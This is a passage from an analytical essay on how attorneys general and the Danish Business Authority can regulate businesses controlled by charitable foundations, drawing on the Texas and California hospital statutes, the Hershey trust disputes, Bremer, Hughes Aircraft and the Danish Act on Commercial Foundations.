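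Kitchen and Fant expected Methodist to provide about $19 million a year, an increase of $14 million. The Texas Observer's *Legislative Notes* (1993) put the increase at $5 million, from $8 million to $13 million. On either estimate, the statute produced millions of dollars of free care that the lawsuit had not.

It also made enforcement simpler. Tax officials could withdraw a hospital's exemption if it fell short of the standard. The attorney general kept his older powers, and Kitchen and Fant argued that a hospital's failure to meet the standard could now count as a breach of its duty to the public. The state health department must still send the attorney general a list every year of nonprofit hospitals that missed the requirements, according to a letter from the Texas Department of State Health Services (2025).

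The Texas record therefore supports the conclusion that a state can make a charity run its business more charitably, through a rule that officials can check. But the only judge to rule on the question thought that the attorney general could not create that rule from a general statement of purpose.

### Conditions on hospital sales

California's attorney general has a power that Texas's lacked. Under state law, a nonprofit needs his consent to sell a hospital or transfer control of it, and he may refuse or attach conditions. The California Corporations Code lets him consider any factor he thinks relevant. Its list of factors starts with concerns from the narrow view, such as a fair price and private gain, but also includes the effect on the availability of health care in the community.

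The regulator reviews a structural decision about who will own the hospital, but his conditions can govern operating decisions for years afterwards. For example, he can require the new owner to keep an emergency department open or to spend a certain amount on charity care. He doesn't have to show that anyone has breached a duty, because the seller can't go ahead without his approval.

Verity Health System's bankruptcy tested how durable such conditions are. In 2015 the attorney general approved a restructuring of the Daughters of Charity Health System, which became Verity. According to the California Attorney General's *Bankruptcy Should Not Be Used as a Means to Evade Responsibility*, the approval came with conditions meant to preserve essential services at six hospitals. Verity filed for bankruptcy in August 2018 and arranged to sell two of them to Santa Clara County, which would not take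 on the conditions.

The U.S. Bankruptcy Court in Los Angeles allowed Verity to sell the two hospitals "free and clear" of them. The attorney general, by then Xavier Becerra, appealed and asked the court to halt the sale during the appeal. Bloomberg Law's *Verity Health Hospital Sale OK'd Despite California's Appeal* reported in February 2019 that the sale would go through anyway.

Attorney General Becerra kept setting conditions as Verity tried to sell its other hospitals. In September 2019 he approved a sale of four, provided that three of them stayed open for at least ten, six and five years respectively. Verity argued that these terms endangered the deal (Becker's Hospital Review, *Conditions on sale of 4 California hospitals endanger deal*, 2019). By 2020 it had separate buyers for some of the same hospitals. Prime Healthcare offered more than $350 million for St. Francis Medical Center,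 and Becerra set 21 conditions, three of which Verity disputed. The American Bankruptcy Institute reported that the judge overruled Becerra's objections and allowed a sale without the obligations Becerra had asserted.

But an agreed order that the U.S. Bankruptcy Court (2020) issued on August 14 still let him enforce his 2020 conditions in state court, except for a group the order called "Additional Conditions".

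Conditions of this kind are weakest at hospitals that are losing money, where patients may need them most. These hospitals have more reason than profitable ones to close their emergency departments. They are also more likely to end up in bankruptcy, where a promise to keep services open lowers the price a buyer will pay and so reduces what creditors recover.

The conditions can also reach a company that has no charitable purpose. In July 2020, during the same bankruptcy, Becerra approved Verity's sale of Seton Medical Center and a smaller hospital to AHMC Healthcare, a for-profit operator. The terms included keeping both hospitals open for at least five and a half years, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *California AG conditionally approves sale of 2 hospitals to AHMC Healthcare* (2020). The California Attorney General later sued AHMC, alleging that it had defied conditions requiring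 emergency, stroke and cardiac care. He was using powers over charities' transactions to contest which medical services a commercial company provided, and he could do so because AHMC had agreed to the conditions when it bought the hospitals.

### When the regulator had enough power

The hardest part of a purpose case is proving what a general phrase requires, and the Texas and California statutes spared the attorney general from having to do so. In Texas an official could compare a hospital's spending with a percentage, and in California its services with a list that the buyer had accepted. A precise enough charter could also provide a standard like these, but neither UPMC's nor Methodist's did.

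A charity may meet a fixed standard without serving its purpose well. A Texas hospital could spend its 4% on patients who were easy to treat and still turn away the sickest. Kitchen and Fant stressed that the formulas were minimums, and the statute also required hospitals to assess their communities' needs. The formula worked tolerably because legislators knew roughly what they wanted and accountants already had ways to measure it.

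A power of consent is so useful partly because delay hurts the seller when a sale needs the regulator's approval. In a lawsuit, the regulator has to persuade a judge, and delay generally favours the charity. Shapiro complained that UPMC was trying to stall until the decrees expired. California and Delaware had the advantage of a consent power when they obtained safety commitments from OpenAI in return for letting it restructure.

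The attorney general has this power only while the charity wants to do something that needs his consent. The hospital law, as published in FindLaw's *California Code, Corporations Code*, exempts transactions "in the usual and regular course" of a nonprofit's activities. If a hospital closes its maternity ward without selling anything, there is no transaction for him to approve. Unless he set a condition about maternity care at the last sale, he would again have to argue about the charter.

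These charities ran their hospitals themselves or through groups they wholly controlled, so UPMC could settle with Highmark, and Methodist could increase its free care, without asking outside investors. That control made compliance easier, but it did not give the state a legal right to demand compliance, as Methodist's victory in court shows.

### Hospitals and commercial subsidiaries

Hospitals may be too favourable a test. Methodist's business, treating patients, was also its charitable work. A grant-making foundation with shares in a drug company does its charitable work by giving away money, while a separate company runs the drug business. Texas and Pennsylvania also argued that the hospitals owed the public something in return for their tax exemptions and donations. A commercial subsidiary ordinarily pays taxes and takes no donations, so a regulator can't make that argument against it.

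The UPMC case partly answers this objection, because UPMC was a parent organisation. Its articles required it to govern and supervise subsidiaries, including hospitals. Pennsylvania accused the parent of breaching its own duty to further the charitable missions of the hospitals it controlled. When its subsidiary UPMC Susquehanna closed a doctors' practice to the employees of one local manufacturer, leaving them 30 days to find other physicians, the state counted that against the parent too. A regulator would have to make the same kind of argument against a foundation that tolerated misconduct in its company.

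UPMC objected that some of the proposed orders would bind organisations that the state hadn't accused of anything or had no authority over, and the settlement left that unresolved. The group's hospitals were themselves charities with much the same purpose as their parent, so Pennsylvania could supervise them directly. As a charity regulator, it could not do the same with a company that sells shares to investors.

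A better answer is that the theory depends on what the purpose covers, whatever the corporate structure. If a foundation exists to make its company's product safe or beneficial, the regulator has a purpose to enforce in the company's business, even if the foundation has never made anything.

Corporate structure still limits the remedy, because a regulator can make a foundation do only what the foundation has the power to do. With 60% of the votes, the car-seat foundation could replace a board that refused to withdraw the faulty seat, but it could not itself withdraw the seat. The new directors would also owe duties to the other shareholders. If they too failed to act, the regulator would have to start again with the foundation.

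## What American attorneys general did at Hershey, Bremer and Hughes Aircraft

Unlike a hospital group, the Hershey trust controls its business only through the votes it holds. The Pennsylvania attorney general's office has supervised the trust through a proposed sale, factory closures, a campaign over child labour and several trustee scandals. That makes Hershey the best American test of whether an attorney general will judge the conduct of a company that a foundation controls but does not run.

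### The planned sale of Hershey

The attorney general's office had helped prompt the sale that it later stopped. According to press reports that Klick and Sitkoff collected, its staff urged the trustees in December 2001 to spread the trust's money over more investments. The staff did not recommend selling the company. The trustees considered having Hershey buy back some of the trust's shares, but decided instead to look for a buyer for the company.

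News of the proposed sale broke on July 25, 2002, and opposition formed within days. The school's alumni association asked the attorney general, Mike Fisher, to remove the trust's leaders. Fisher and his Democratic opponent in the race for governor, Ed Rendell, both opposed the sale. Fisher's office warned of "profoundly negative consequences" for the area, including lost jobs and a smaller tax base, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Battle Between Hershey Trust and Pennsylvania Turns Bitter*.

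On August 6 Fisher met several trustees and urged them to diversify some other way, but they decided to go ahead. Six days later he petitioned the Orphans' Court of Dauphin County, which has jurisdiction over the trust, to make the trustees show why a sale should not need the court's approval. On August 23 he also asked for an injunction to stop them from committing to a sale while the court considered the petition.

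His main witness at the hearing on September 3 was Richard Zimmerman, a former chief executive of Hershey. Zimmerman expected a buyer to cut duplicate jobs and then close the less efficient plants, probably starting with the main factory in Hershey, which was nearly a hundred years old. The trustees' investment adviser testified that the trust's investments were twice as risky as those of a typical college or independent school, but admitted that they had always earned enough to run the school.

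Fisher conceded in his appeal brief that the trust was "imprudently" undiversified and that diversifying would be desirable. He argued only that the trustees did not need to do it within weeks. So he wanted the court to weigh harm to Hershey's workers and neighbours against a step he agreed would make the trust safer, and was not accusing the trustees of carelessness with the school's assets.

### Judge Morgan's reasons

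Judge Warren Morgan granted the injunction on September 4 and explained it six days later. President Judge Colins attached Morgan's opinion to the appeals court's decision in *In Re Milton Hershey School Trust* (2002).

Morgan first reasoned that a sale would harm the public. When bidders compete for a company, he wrote, the winner usually pays a premium and then cuts costs to earn it back, so a sale would probably lead to "reduced work forces" and perhaps to plants being moved. He agreed with Fisher that every charitable trust exists for the public, and he treated its property as partly public. An attorney general could therefore ask whether a trustee's use of a power was "inimical to the public interest", even if the deed allowed it.

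He also suspected that the trustees had abused their discretion. A court ordinarily leaves investment decisions to trustees if the deed gives them the power, but Morgan thought this case might be an exception, for several reasons:

- Milton Hershey had kept the controlling interest as almost the trust's only asset from 1918 until he died in 1945, and had put the school, the company and the trustee in the same small town.
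- The company was not in financial difficulty. In 1999 the trust's own officers had told Morgan's court that they had more accumulated income than the school needed, about $750 million of it.
- Pennsylvania's 1999 statute on prudent investment did not require existing trusts to diversify.
- The trustees had not explained why they couldn't sell some shares and still keep control.

The argument about discretion is fairly conventional, because it concerns whether the trustees were doing their duty to the school. An obvious reply is that having had enough income in the past does not protect a school from the risk of relying on one company.

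The argument about public harm was much bolder, because it made factory jobs relevant to the supervision of a charity whose deed mentions only a school. Even so, Morgan used it to review a sale. To apply it to a factory closure, an attorney general would have to argue that the trustees had harmed the public by not using their votes to prevent the closure. Nobody had made that argument, so Morgan did not consider it.

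### What the appeal court left open

The appeal court upheld the injunction on September 18 by four votes to one. It did not decide the trustees' argument that an attorney general could not block a lawful sale of trust property in the name of protecting the public. Colins called this issue important but "not the focus of our review". Because the appeal was over a preliminary injunction, the court asked only whether the trial judge had "apparently reasonable grounds". It found that he did, partly because nobody could undo a completed sale, and told Morgan to rule on the merits within 30 days.

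Judge Dante Pellegrini, who dissented, agreed the order was reasonable but thought it had no basis in law. He reviewed the three older Pennsylvania cases Morgan had relied on. One was about a founder who wanted no trustee married to a non-Protestant, another about heirs who tried to end a trust for an orphans' home without notifying the public's representative, and the third about a naval college that a dead man's estate could not afford. Pellegrini concluded that these cases let an attorney general enforce the terms of a charity and protect the people it serves, who at Hershey were the pupils.

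Pellegrini also cited a Pennsylvania statute that lets a court restrain a sale if the governing document does not authorize it, but Hershey's deed did. He thought Fisher had come to court too early, because nobody could know what a buyer would promise or whom the sale would hurt until the trustees had negotiated an agreement. If Fisher could intervene before then, he could take part in the decisions of every charity in the state.

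Morgan's worry about timing was reasonable, because experts for both sides expected a sale within weeks and possibly days. But his order went further than this worry required, prohibiting even an "understanding" that could commit the trustees to sell. If he had let them sign a contract that depended on the court's approval, he would have kept control of the outcome, and everyone could have argued about actual terms.

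The day before the appeal court ruled, the trustees met in Valley Forge and deliberated for ten hours. Their chairman had received death threats and was living with an armed guard. William Wrigley came to promise that his company would keep the local Hershey factories open. The trustees voted ten to seven to reject every bid, so no court ever had to decide whether Fisher had the authority he claimed.

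The attorney general's office has nevertheless used the case as a precedent. Its entry in *Charitable Trusts and Organizations and the Role of Pennsylvania's Attorney General* credits the appeal court with saying that an attorney general may ask whether a trustee's authorised act is "inimical to the public interest". The quotation comes from the attached opinion by Morgan, the trial judge, who was giving a provisional view on a question that the appeal court expressly declined to answer. Komoroski, in *The Hershey Trust's quest to diversify*, proposed the opposite rule, that an attorney general's power should be limited where a deed gives trustees discretion over investments and they diversify in good faith.

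### Notice, new trustees and a new statute

Fisher returned to court in October to seek a legally binding commitment from the trustees not to sell, according to Just Food's *USA Hershey battle returns to courtroom today*. Convenience Store News' *Judge Blasts Hershey Trust Board* reported that Morgan instead dismissed the injunction as moot but ordered the trustees to give the attorney general "prompt written notice" of any intention to sell the controlling stake. He also described the trustees, only four of whom lived near Hershey, as "distant and disconnected from the charitable interests they serve".

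In November Fisher, who had just lost the election, announced that ten trustees were leaving, including all seven who had voted to sell. Progressive Grocer's *Hershey Trust Reorganizes Board* reported that the board would be smaller and have four new members, all local. The trustees voted for these changes themselves, but after the events of that autumn, their decision was probably not entirely voluntary.

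Pennsylvania's legislature also passed a statute, signed on November 6, 2002, that required trustees to consider a business's economic impact on its community when making investment and management decisions. The statute made it hard for a charitable trust to give up control of a listed company received from its founder. If the attorney general objected, the trustees had to show by "clear and convincing evidence" that the sale was necessary.

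An amendment in 2004 reduced this burden considerably. Under Pennsylvania Consolidated Statutes' *Prudent investor rule* (2021), the trustees must give the attorney general 60 days' notice, and the company must give its Pennsylvania employees 30 days' notice. The attorney general then has 30 days to go to court, where the burden of proof is now his. He must show that it is more likely than not that:

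1. the transaction is unnecessary for the company's future economic viability, and
2. the court must prevent it in order to avoid a breach of the investment rule or damage to the charitable purpose.

The legislature thus gave the attorney general clear authority over decisions that would give up voting control, the kind that had caused the dispute. The trustees need not notify him if Hershey closes a factory or changes its cocoa suppliers. If a court approves a sale under these rules, it must make sure that certain statutory protections for severance pay and labour contracts apply to the company. These protections do not cover workers who lose their jobs while the trust still owns the company.

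The duty to consider the community covers "management decisions" as well as investments, so an attorney general could argue that it applies whenever trustees vote their shares. Even then, the trustees would only have to consider the effect on the town, and they could still let a factory close.

### The factory closures of 2007

In February 2007, Hershey announced a move to Mexico that would cut 1,500 of its roughly 13,000 jobs, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hershey to cut jobs, build plant in Mexico*. The Honolulu Advertiser reported that about 3,000 workers would lose their jobs, as many as 900 of them in the town of Hershey. Local coverage suggests that the lower figure is the net reduction, since Hershey expected to replace 3,000 workers at home with 1,500 in Mexico. The company hoped to save as much as $190 million a year by 2010.

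Fisher's witness had predicted such losses under a new owner. If protecting jobs in Hershey was a good enough reason to stop the trustees from selling, it should also have been a reason to ask what they were doing about the closures. But there is no known public request for the attorney general to intervene, nor any known petition by his office or statement that it would not act. Someone may have raised the matter privately. The lack of a known response is not evidence that the office considered its powers and found them insufficient.

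Federal officials dealt with some of the consequences. A company official applied to the U.S. Department of Labor on behalf of workers at Hershey's plant in Naugatuck, Connecticut, which made Mounds and Almond Joy bars, and the department found that Hershey had shifted part of its production to Mexico. Such a finding helps workers who lose their jobs because of trade qualify for aid, but it does not keep a plant open.

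The trust could influence the company. In October 2007 its chairman, LeRoy Zimmerman, wrote to Hershey's directors to complain that the share price had grown at half the rate of the S&P 500 since January 2002. (He was a former attorney general of Pennsylvania, not the Richard Zimmerman who was a witness in 2002.) Within weeks the trust had replaced most of the directors. But when The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Hershey Co. losing money while preserving its trust* (2008) examined the trust's role, after Hershey had said it would also close its plant in Reading, the trust's spokesman said that the trust "doesn't weigh in on the ebbs and flows of daily activity".

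The trustees had a financial reason not to oppose the closures. The trust owned about 31% of Hershey, so its share of a $190 million saving would be nearly $60 million a year before tax. An attorney general who pressed the trustees to keep the factories open would have been asking them to give up money for the school to help the town. Fisher had asked for the same sacrifice in 2002, on a larger scale. But selling the shares required the trustees to act, which a court could forbid, whereas Hershey could close a factory without any action by the trustees.

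### Child labour and cocoa

In June 2012 five campaign groups appealed to Hershey over child labour on the farms that grow its cocoa. *Groups Call On Hershey To Stop Child Labor*, their press release, cites a Tulane University estimate that 1.8 million children work on cocoa farms in West Africa, some in dangerous conditions or as victims of trafficking. The groups complained that Hershey had promised to certify only two of its chocolate lines, while its competitor Mars had promised to certify all its cocoa by 2020.

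They addressed the appeal to Hershey's chief executive and to the Hershey Trust, and accused both of betraying Milton Hershey's legacy of caring for children. This comes close to the purpose theory, since it implies that a foundation created for children should not profit from child labour. It would have been a weak legal argument, because the deed reserves the trust's income exclusively for the school, and a regulator could not easily have read into it a duty to children on other continents.

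The groups' press release does not mention the attorney general, and there is no known request to his office over cocoa. The pressure on Hershey came from others. In Fortune's *Chocolate and child labor a hurdle for Hershey* (2012), an investment specialist at Praxis Mutual Funds said he had been discussing these issues with the company since 2009. The article also reports that by November 2012 Hershey had announced that all its cocoa would have third-party certification by 2020.

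The federal Labor Department, an ordinary regulator, also responded to working conditions at a Pennsylvania plant that packed Hershey's chocolates. It announced fines of $283,000 against the plant's operator for health and safety violations and accused the operator of covering up serious injuries. The department could act against the operator directly, without having to consider who controlled Hershey or what Milton Hershey had wanted.

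### The trustees ask about Cadbury

The trust itself once raised a business decision with the attorney general. Hershey was considering a $17 billion bid for Cadbury, the British chocolate maker, which Kraft was also trying to buy. Hall's *Hershey Trust asks state AG's OK on Cadbury-WSJ* relayed a report that at least one trustee had contacted the attorney general, Tom Corbett, to find out whether he would try to block a purchase. People in Corbett's office said they understood why Hershey might want to bid, but needed more specific information before deciding whether to support or oppose it.

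A company's board normally decides whether to buy a competitor. But this bid was so large that it might have affected control of Hershey. Hershey was worth only $8.9 billion at the end of 2007, so it would probably have had to issue many new shares, which could have reduced the trust's share of the votes. Corbett may therefore have had a claim to be consulted about the bid as a structural decision.

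Corbett's office did not say whether it had power over the purchase. Hershey did not buy Cadbury, and Fortune's *Mondelez's Bid May Find Gaps in Hershey's Armor* (2016) reported that the trust had prevented a bid. The uncertainty about Corbett could easily have influenced the trustees, who remembered what had happened to their predecessors in 2002, but whether it did is unknown. An attorney general can affect a company's plans in this way without filing anything in court, and the public may never find out.

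### Trustees' pay and conflicts of interest

Most of the office's dealings with the Hershey trust have concerned the trustees' own behaviour. In the summer of 2002, as the dispute over the sale was beginning, Fisher finished an investigation that the alumni association had requested. Zehr (2002), in *Hershey School Part of Fight Over Candy Giant*, reported that the trustees agreed to stop serving on the boards of companies the trust controlled, including Hershey Foods, and to admit more children from very poor families.

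The ban on overlapping boards reduced conflicts of interest, but an attorney general who wanted the trustees to police the business would be unlikely to choose it. Pennsylvania did not keep to the ban, and by 2016 three trustees were again on Hershey's board.

The office reached another settlement in 2003 to limit self-dealing, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Critics Question Whether AG Office Demands Will Reform Hershey Trust* (2016). In 2013 it reached an agreement to limit the board's pay, after investigating claims that the trustees were paid too much and had used school money to buy a golf course. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Pa. Asks 3 Board Members to Resign From Hershey Trust* (2016) reported that the office soon asked the trust to make the pay cuts it had promised and to remove members who had served more than ten years.

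The trust was in some disorder by then. It had investigated one trustee over his role in getting his son an internship at a firm that managed its investments, and had fired an executive who pleaded guilty to fraud over campaign contributions. The attorney general's office threatened to go to court to remove trustees unless they settled by the end of July. Fortune's *Hershey Trust Reform Deal Is Announced By Pennsylvania AG* (2016) gives the main terms:

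- Trustees may serve for no more than ten years.
- Their pay may not exceed $110,000.
- Three long-serving trustees had to leave by the end of 2016, and the chairwoman by the end of 2017.

The office would also have 30 days to object to each new trustee, according to Fortune's *Hershey Trust Reaches In-Principle Reform Agreement* (2016), which relied on people familiar with the talks. They said the pay limit excluded what trustees earned from Hershey or other affiliates. Three of the trustees were also Hershey directors, but the reported terms concern only their role at the trust.

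These negotiations took place just after Mondelez, the maker of Oreo, had offered $23 billion for Hershey and the trust had turned it down. Fortune suggested that a more stable board might be more willing to reconsider a sale. A regulator can therefore affect a company's future by changing who sits on the foundation's board, even if it has no opinion about the company. But the critics said questionable spending had continued after two agreements. An office that had such trouble holding a dozen trustees to limits on their own pay would also have difficulty supervising business operations such as a cocoa supply chain.

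Since then the office has pressed the trust to do more for children. In *AG Shapiro Comments on Hershey Trust Proposal to Serve More Children* (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, 2020), Josh Shapiro said he had challenged the board to use its accumulated income. He was enforcing the charitable purpose, but in the charity's own work, where the deed gave him terms to enforce. This fits the role the office described in legislative testimony, ensuring that charities "lawfully pursue their charitable missions" (Pennsylvania Office of Attorney General, 2023).

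### The Otto Bremer Trust and its bank

The Otto Bremer Trust, a charity in St. Paul, Minnesota, owned 92% of the shares in a regional bank holding company, Bremer Financial, but only 20% of the votes. The bank's employees had most of the other votes, so strictly speaking the trust did not control the company. Most of the trust's shares were nonvoting, but they gained votes if the trust transferred them to someone else.

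In October 2019 the trustees sold 725,000 of these shares to a group of investment funds, hoping to bring about a sale of the whole bank. The transferred shares and the trust's existing voting shares would together have carried just over half the votes. The bank refused to recognise the transfer, and lawsuits followed. In 2020 Minnesota's attorney general, Keith Ellison, asked a court to remove all three trustees over the share sale and their personal conduct.

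Unlike Milton Hershey's deed, Otto Bremer's trust instrument restricted sales of the bank's stock, so Ellison could rely on the founder's own words. But in 2022 the judge removed only one trustee, mainly for personal misconduct such as using the trust's resources for his private business. The other two trustees, who had also approved the share sale, stayed. The state's court of appeals and supreme court upheld the removal.

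Ellison's case covered a structural decision and self-dealing, not whom the bank lent to or how it treated its customers. State and federal banking regulators already supervise lending and the treatment of customers, so an attorney general would have had little reason to address these matters through the trust.

### Hughes Aircraft and its missiles

Hughes Aircraft would have been easier for a regulator to reach, because a charity owned all of it. In 1953 Howard Hughes gave the company, a large weapons manufacturer, to the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a Delaware medical research charity. He made himself the institute's only trustee. He died in 1976 without a valid will or a clear successor, and his executives went on running the institute.

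Delaware's attorney general asked the state's Court of Chancery to decide who should govern the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, which owned Hughes Aircraft. In *Oberly v. Howard Hughes Medical Institute* (1984), the court held that it could appoint new trustees, and did so that spring. In 1985 the new trustees sold Hughes Aircraft to General Motors for about $5 billion.

In the summer of 1984, the American armed forces stopped accepting missiles from Hughes Aircraft's plant in Tucson, Arizona, because of poor workmanship. The Pentagon was the customer, and it had inspectors who understood missiles and the power to withhold payment. It is not known whether Delaware's attorney general took up the matter or decided not to. The attorney general would have found it hard to connect the problem to the institute's purpose of medical research, except by arguing that bad missiles reduced the value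 of the institute's only large asset.

### The interventions by level

No attorney general in these cases is on record as refusing to intervene in operating decisions. Corbett's office came closest over Cadbury, when it put off answering. In the other cases the record is blank, so the office may have thought it had no power, preferred not to use it, or never been asked.

| Level | Case | What the attorney general did | Result |
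|---|---|---|---|
| Asset preservation | Hershey, golf course, by 2013 | Investigated the use of school money | Agreement with the trust |
| Self-dealing | Hershey, overlapping boards, 2002 | Investigated conflicts of interest | Trustees agreed to leave company boards |
| Self-dealing | Hershey, 2003, 2013 and 2016 | Negotiated limits on self-dealing, pay and terms | Three settlements, with complaints that the first two failed |
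| Self-dealing | Bremer, trustees' conduct, 2020 | Asked a court to remove three trustees | Court removed one |
| Structural | Hershey, planned sale, 2002 | Obtained an injunction | Trustees abandoned the sale; ten later left |
| Structural | Bremer, share sale, 2019 | Cited it as a reason to remove the trustees | Two who had approved it stayed |
| Structural | Hughes, control of the institute, to 1984 | Asked a court to settle who governed it | Court appointed new trustees |
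| Structural or operating | Hershey, possible bid for Cadbury | Gave no view without more information | Hershey did not buy Cadbury |
| Operating | Hershey, factory closures, 2007 | No action known | No request or refusal known |
| Operating | Hershey, child labour in cocoa, 2012 | No action known | No request or refusal known |
| Operating | Hughes, missile quality, 1984 | No action known | Pentagon stopped accepting missiles |
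| The charity's own work | Hershey school, 2002 and 2020 | Pressed for poorer pupils and more spending on children | Trust changed admissions and proposed new programmes |

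## What the Danish authority has and has not examined

The Danish Business Authority can cut the pay of a foundation's directors on its own, whereas Pennsylvania's attorney general needed two agreements to limit what the Hershey trustees paid themselves. In one case, the authority reduced the fees of a board that had raised its combined pay for 2008 from 85,000 kroner to 862,500, though it met in person only three times that year. The report of an official committee on the regulation of business-owning foundations reprints part of the decision (Erhvervsfondsudvalget 2012).

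A specialised regulator therefore has stronger powers than an attorney general, who usually has to persuade a judge. The authority issues orders itself, and a foundation that objects then has four weeks to appeal to a business appeals board. But these powers would do little for product safety if the authority could use them only on the foundation's own affairs.

### Powers under the Danish Act

The authority supervises only legality, and according to Erhvervsfondsudvalget it does not judge whether a board's business decisions are sensible. The experts who prepared the original law did not intend to give the supervisor powers like those of a company's shareholders.

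The committee also decided against having auditors examine how well each foundation was managed, as they do for public bodies. It reasoned that auditors can compare one school or hospital with another, but that business-owning foundations differ too much in their purposes and activities. This objection is practical, like the difficulty Texas had with charity care until its legislature set a figure.

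The section numbers below come from Retsinformation's *Bekendtgørelse af lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde*, the 2025 text of the Act on Commercial Foundations.

| Section | What the authority can do | Could it touch an operating decision? |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | Demand information, and order the foundation's managers to correct a breach of the Act or the charter | Yes, if the charter covers how the business behaves |
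| 25 | Appoint an investigator | Yes, but the investigator can only report on it |
| 44–45 | Remove an unworthy or unsuitable director | Indirectly, if a failure to oversee the company made the director unsuitable |
| 46 | Order the board to dismiss an executive who clearly falls short | No, because it covers only the foundation's own executives |
| 61 | Refuse consent to an extraordinary transaction | Only if the decision endangered the charter or the foundation's survival |
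| 79 | Order larger or smaller distributions | Indirectly, by changing how much cash the company keeps |
| 89–90 | Approve or impose changes to the charter | Rarely, because ordinary business decisions need no change to the charter |

The law on directors has become stricter since the committee reported. In 2012 the authority could remove a director for unsuitability only if he was "clearly" unsuitable, and the present Act omits that word.

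Section 6 also gives some support to the view that a regulator should check whether the business serves the foundation's charitable purpose. If several foundations could count as a company's parent, the parent under the Act is the one that actually controls the company's financial and operating decisions. So Danish law accepts that a foundation may control such decisions, and a board with that control can't easily claim that the company's conduct is none of its concern. But section 38 requires the board to serve only the foundation's purpose and interests, which may not include the safety of the company's customers.

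### How far the authority has looked into subsidiaries

The authority can learn a good deal about a company it does not supervise. Under section 65, a subsidiary must give its parent foundation the information needed to assess the group's position, and the authority can then demand the information it needs from the foundation. The foundation's auditor must also report any well-founded suspicion that the foundation's managers are liable for acts affecting its companies, creditors or employees.

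If the board's answers are unsatisfactory, the authority can appoint an investigator, typically an experienced lawyer helped by an accounting firm. It can do this without suspecting wrongdoing. The drafters of the original law thought it might, for example, want to know why a foundation's finances had worsened. Erhvervsfondsudvalget confirms that an investigation can cover subsidiaries. But investigations are expensive, the foundation pays for them, and the authority had used only three in the ten years before the committee's report. In all three cases the board had failed to look after the foundation's purpose and interests, and in some a strong executive had in effect taken over from the board.

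One investigation led the authority to remove directors. They had made decisions on very poor information, exposed the foundation to large losses, kept the authority uninformed and failed to control the managers of the foundation's subsidiaries effectively. Because of that last failure, the case is the closest known Danish precedent for holding a foundation's directors responsible for what happens inside a company. The precedent is only partial, because the committee lists the failure alongside several others and mentions financial risk to the foundation but no harm to anyone outside it.

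The authority has also affected how much money a company keeps. In a very few cases, a subsidiary had large free reserves but paid its parent foundation no dividends, so the foundation could not support the charities named in its charter. The authority ordered the foundation's board to demand dividends. New York's attorney general had tried to get overdue dividends for charities by suing the companies, but the courts stopped him in *Lefkowitz v. Lebensfeld*. The Danish authority avoided that problem by giving its order to the foundation, as the company's owner.

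Such an order can affect the business, because a company that pays out its reserves has less to spend on factories or research. But the authority was trying to get the foundation's money to its intended recipients, and it let the company's managers decide how to run the business with what remained.

In a smaller case, the authority, Erhvervsstyrelsen (2018), dealt mainly with an unlawful loan and distribution to a foundation's director, but it also asked the board to explain a subsidiary's breach of the value-added tax rules. That question was about the company's own conduct, but it concerned compliance with a definite rule. Asking whether a lawful product was safe enough would have required much more judgement.

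### The faulty car seat under Danish law

Suppose the car-seat foundation were Danish, and its directors knew about the faulty buckle but did nothing. If its charter committed it to making car travel safer for children, the authority could argue that the directors were breaching the charter and use section 24 to order them to correct the breach. The directors would then have to use the foundation's 60% of the votes to press for a remedy. If they refused, the authority could remove them as unsuitable.

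The wording of the Act seems to permit such an order, but none is known. A board would probably reply that it had judged other safety work more useful, and that the authority may not second-guess a business decision. The appeals board or a court would have to decide whether the dispute was about the charter or business judgement.

The authority would have a harder case if the charter only required the foundation to support children's hospitals. It could still act if the faulty buckle put the foundation's money at risk, perhaps because lawsuits might ruin the company. Directors who had never asked how the company was handling the fault would then resemble those the authority removed for failing to control their subsidiaries. But if a recall would cost more than the lawsuits, the foundation would be richer if the company kept selling the seats, and its regulator would have no obvious ground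 for objecting. Officials who enforce product-safety law could still act against the company.

Danish charters often make owning and developing a company part of the foundation's purpose. A duty to keep a company strong mainly gives the authority a reason to worry about that company's finances. The drafters of the original law noted that if a foundation exists only to run a business, serving its purpose and building up its reserves are the same thing. The authority could enforce little more than solvency unless a charter specified how the company should treat its customers or what its products should achieve.

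A bill introduced on June 25, 2026 would make the board's duty to serve the foundation's purpose more explicit. Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ændring af lov om erhvervsdrivende fonde* (2026) would add to section 38 that the board must realise the purposes in the charter, "including through distributions". The word "including" implies that giving money away is only one way to do this, and the directors' votes in a company could be another. However, the minister's statement to parliament, Lidegaard's *Skriftlig fremsættelse* (2026), gives the bill's main aim as reducing burdens on these foundations, so he probably did not also intend the authority to supervise their companies' products.

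### Changes of ownership and control

The authority has much clearer power over structural decisions. Under section 61, a foundation needs the authority's consent for any extraordinary transaction that might make the charter impossible to follow or threaten the foundation's survival. The drafters meant decisions that come close to requiring a charter change. They also noted that a transaction could be extraordinary for one foundation but not for a very large one, so foundations that own the biggest companies may need consent less often.

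A typical case involves a subsidiary that needs more capital than its foundation can provide. The authority has several times allowed an outside investor to buy into such a company. According to Erhvervsfondsudvalget, consent of this kind suits an investor who will stay for about three to five years. The authority asks for:

- an account of the foundation's finances from its board,
- a statement from its auditor, and
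- a realistic prospect that the foundation can return to its earlier position.

If the foundation is unlikely to recover its position, it must apply to change its charter. Changing the purpose also requires the consent of a second public body, Civilstyrelsen (the Department of Civil Affairs).

In these cases the authority considers business prospects, since it compares what would happen to the foundation and its companies if it agreed or refused. So legality supervision involves more than reading charters. But the authority considers these prospects to decide whether the foundation can keep its company and its purpose. The matters the committee lists do not include the company's treatment of its workers or customers.

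The Hershey trustees would have had a clearer procedure in Denmark when considering the bid for Cadbury. They would have needed consent if issuing new shares would have left the trust with fewer votes than its charter required. Otherwise, they could probably have gone ahead without it, unless the purchase put the trust's survival at risk.

In another case, two branches of a family each held half the seats on a foundation's board, and the chairman's casting vote gave one branch control. The conflict between them was blocking necessary financial and business decisions. The authority initiated a charter change that added a neutral director, chosen by a business organisation, and it considered the board able to work again. It did not tell the directors which business decisions to make.

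### What the published decisions cover

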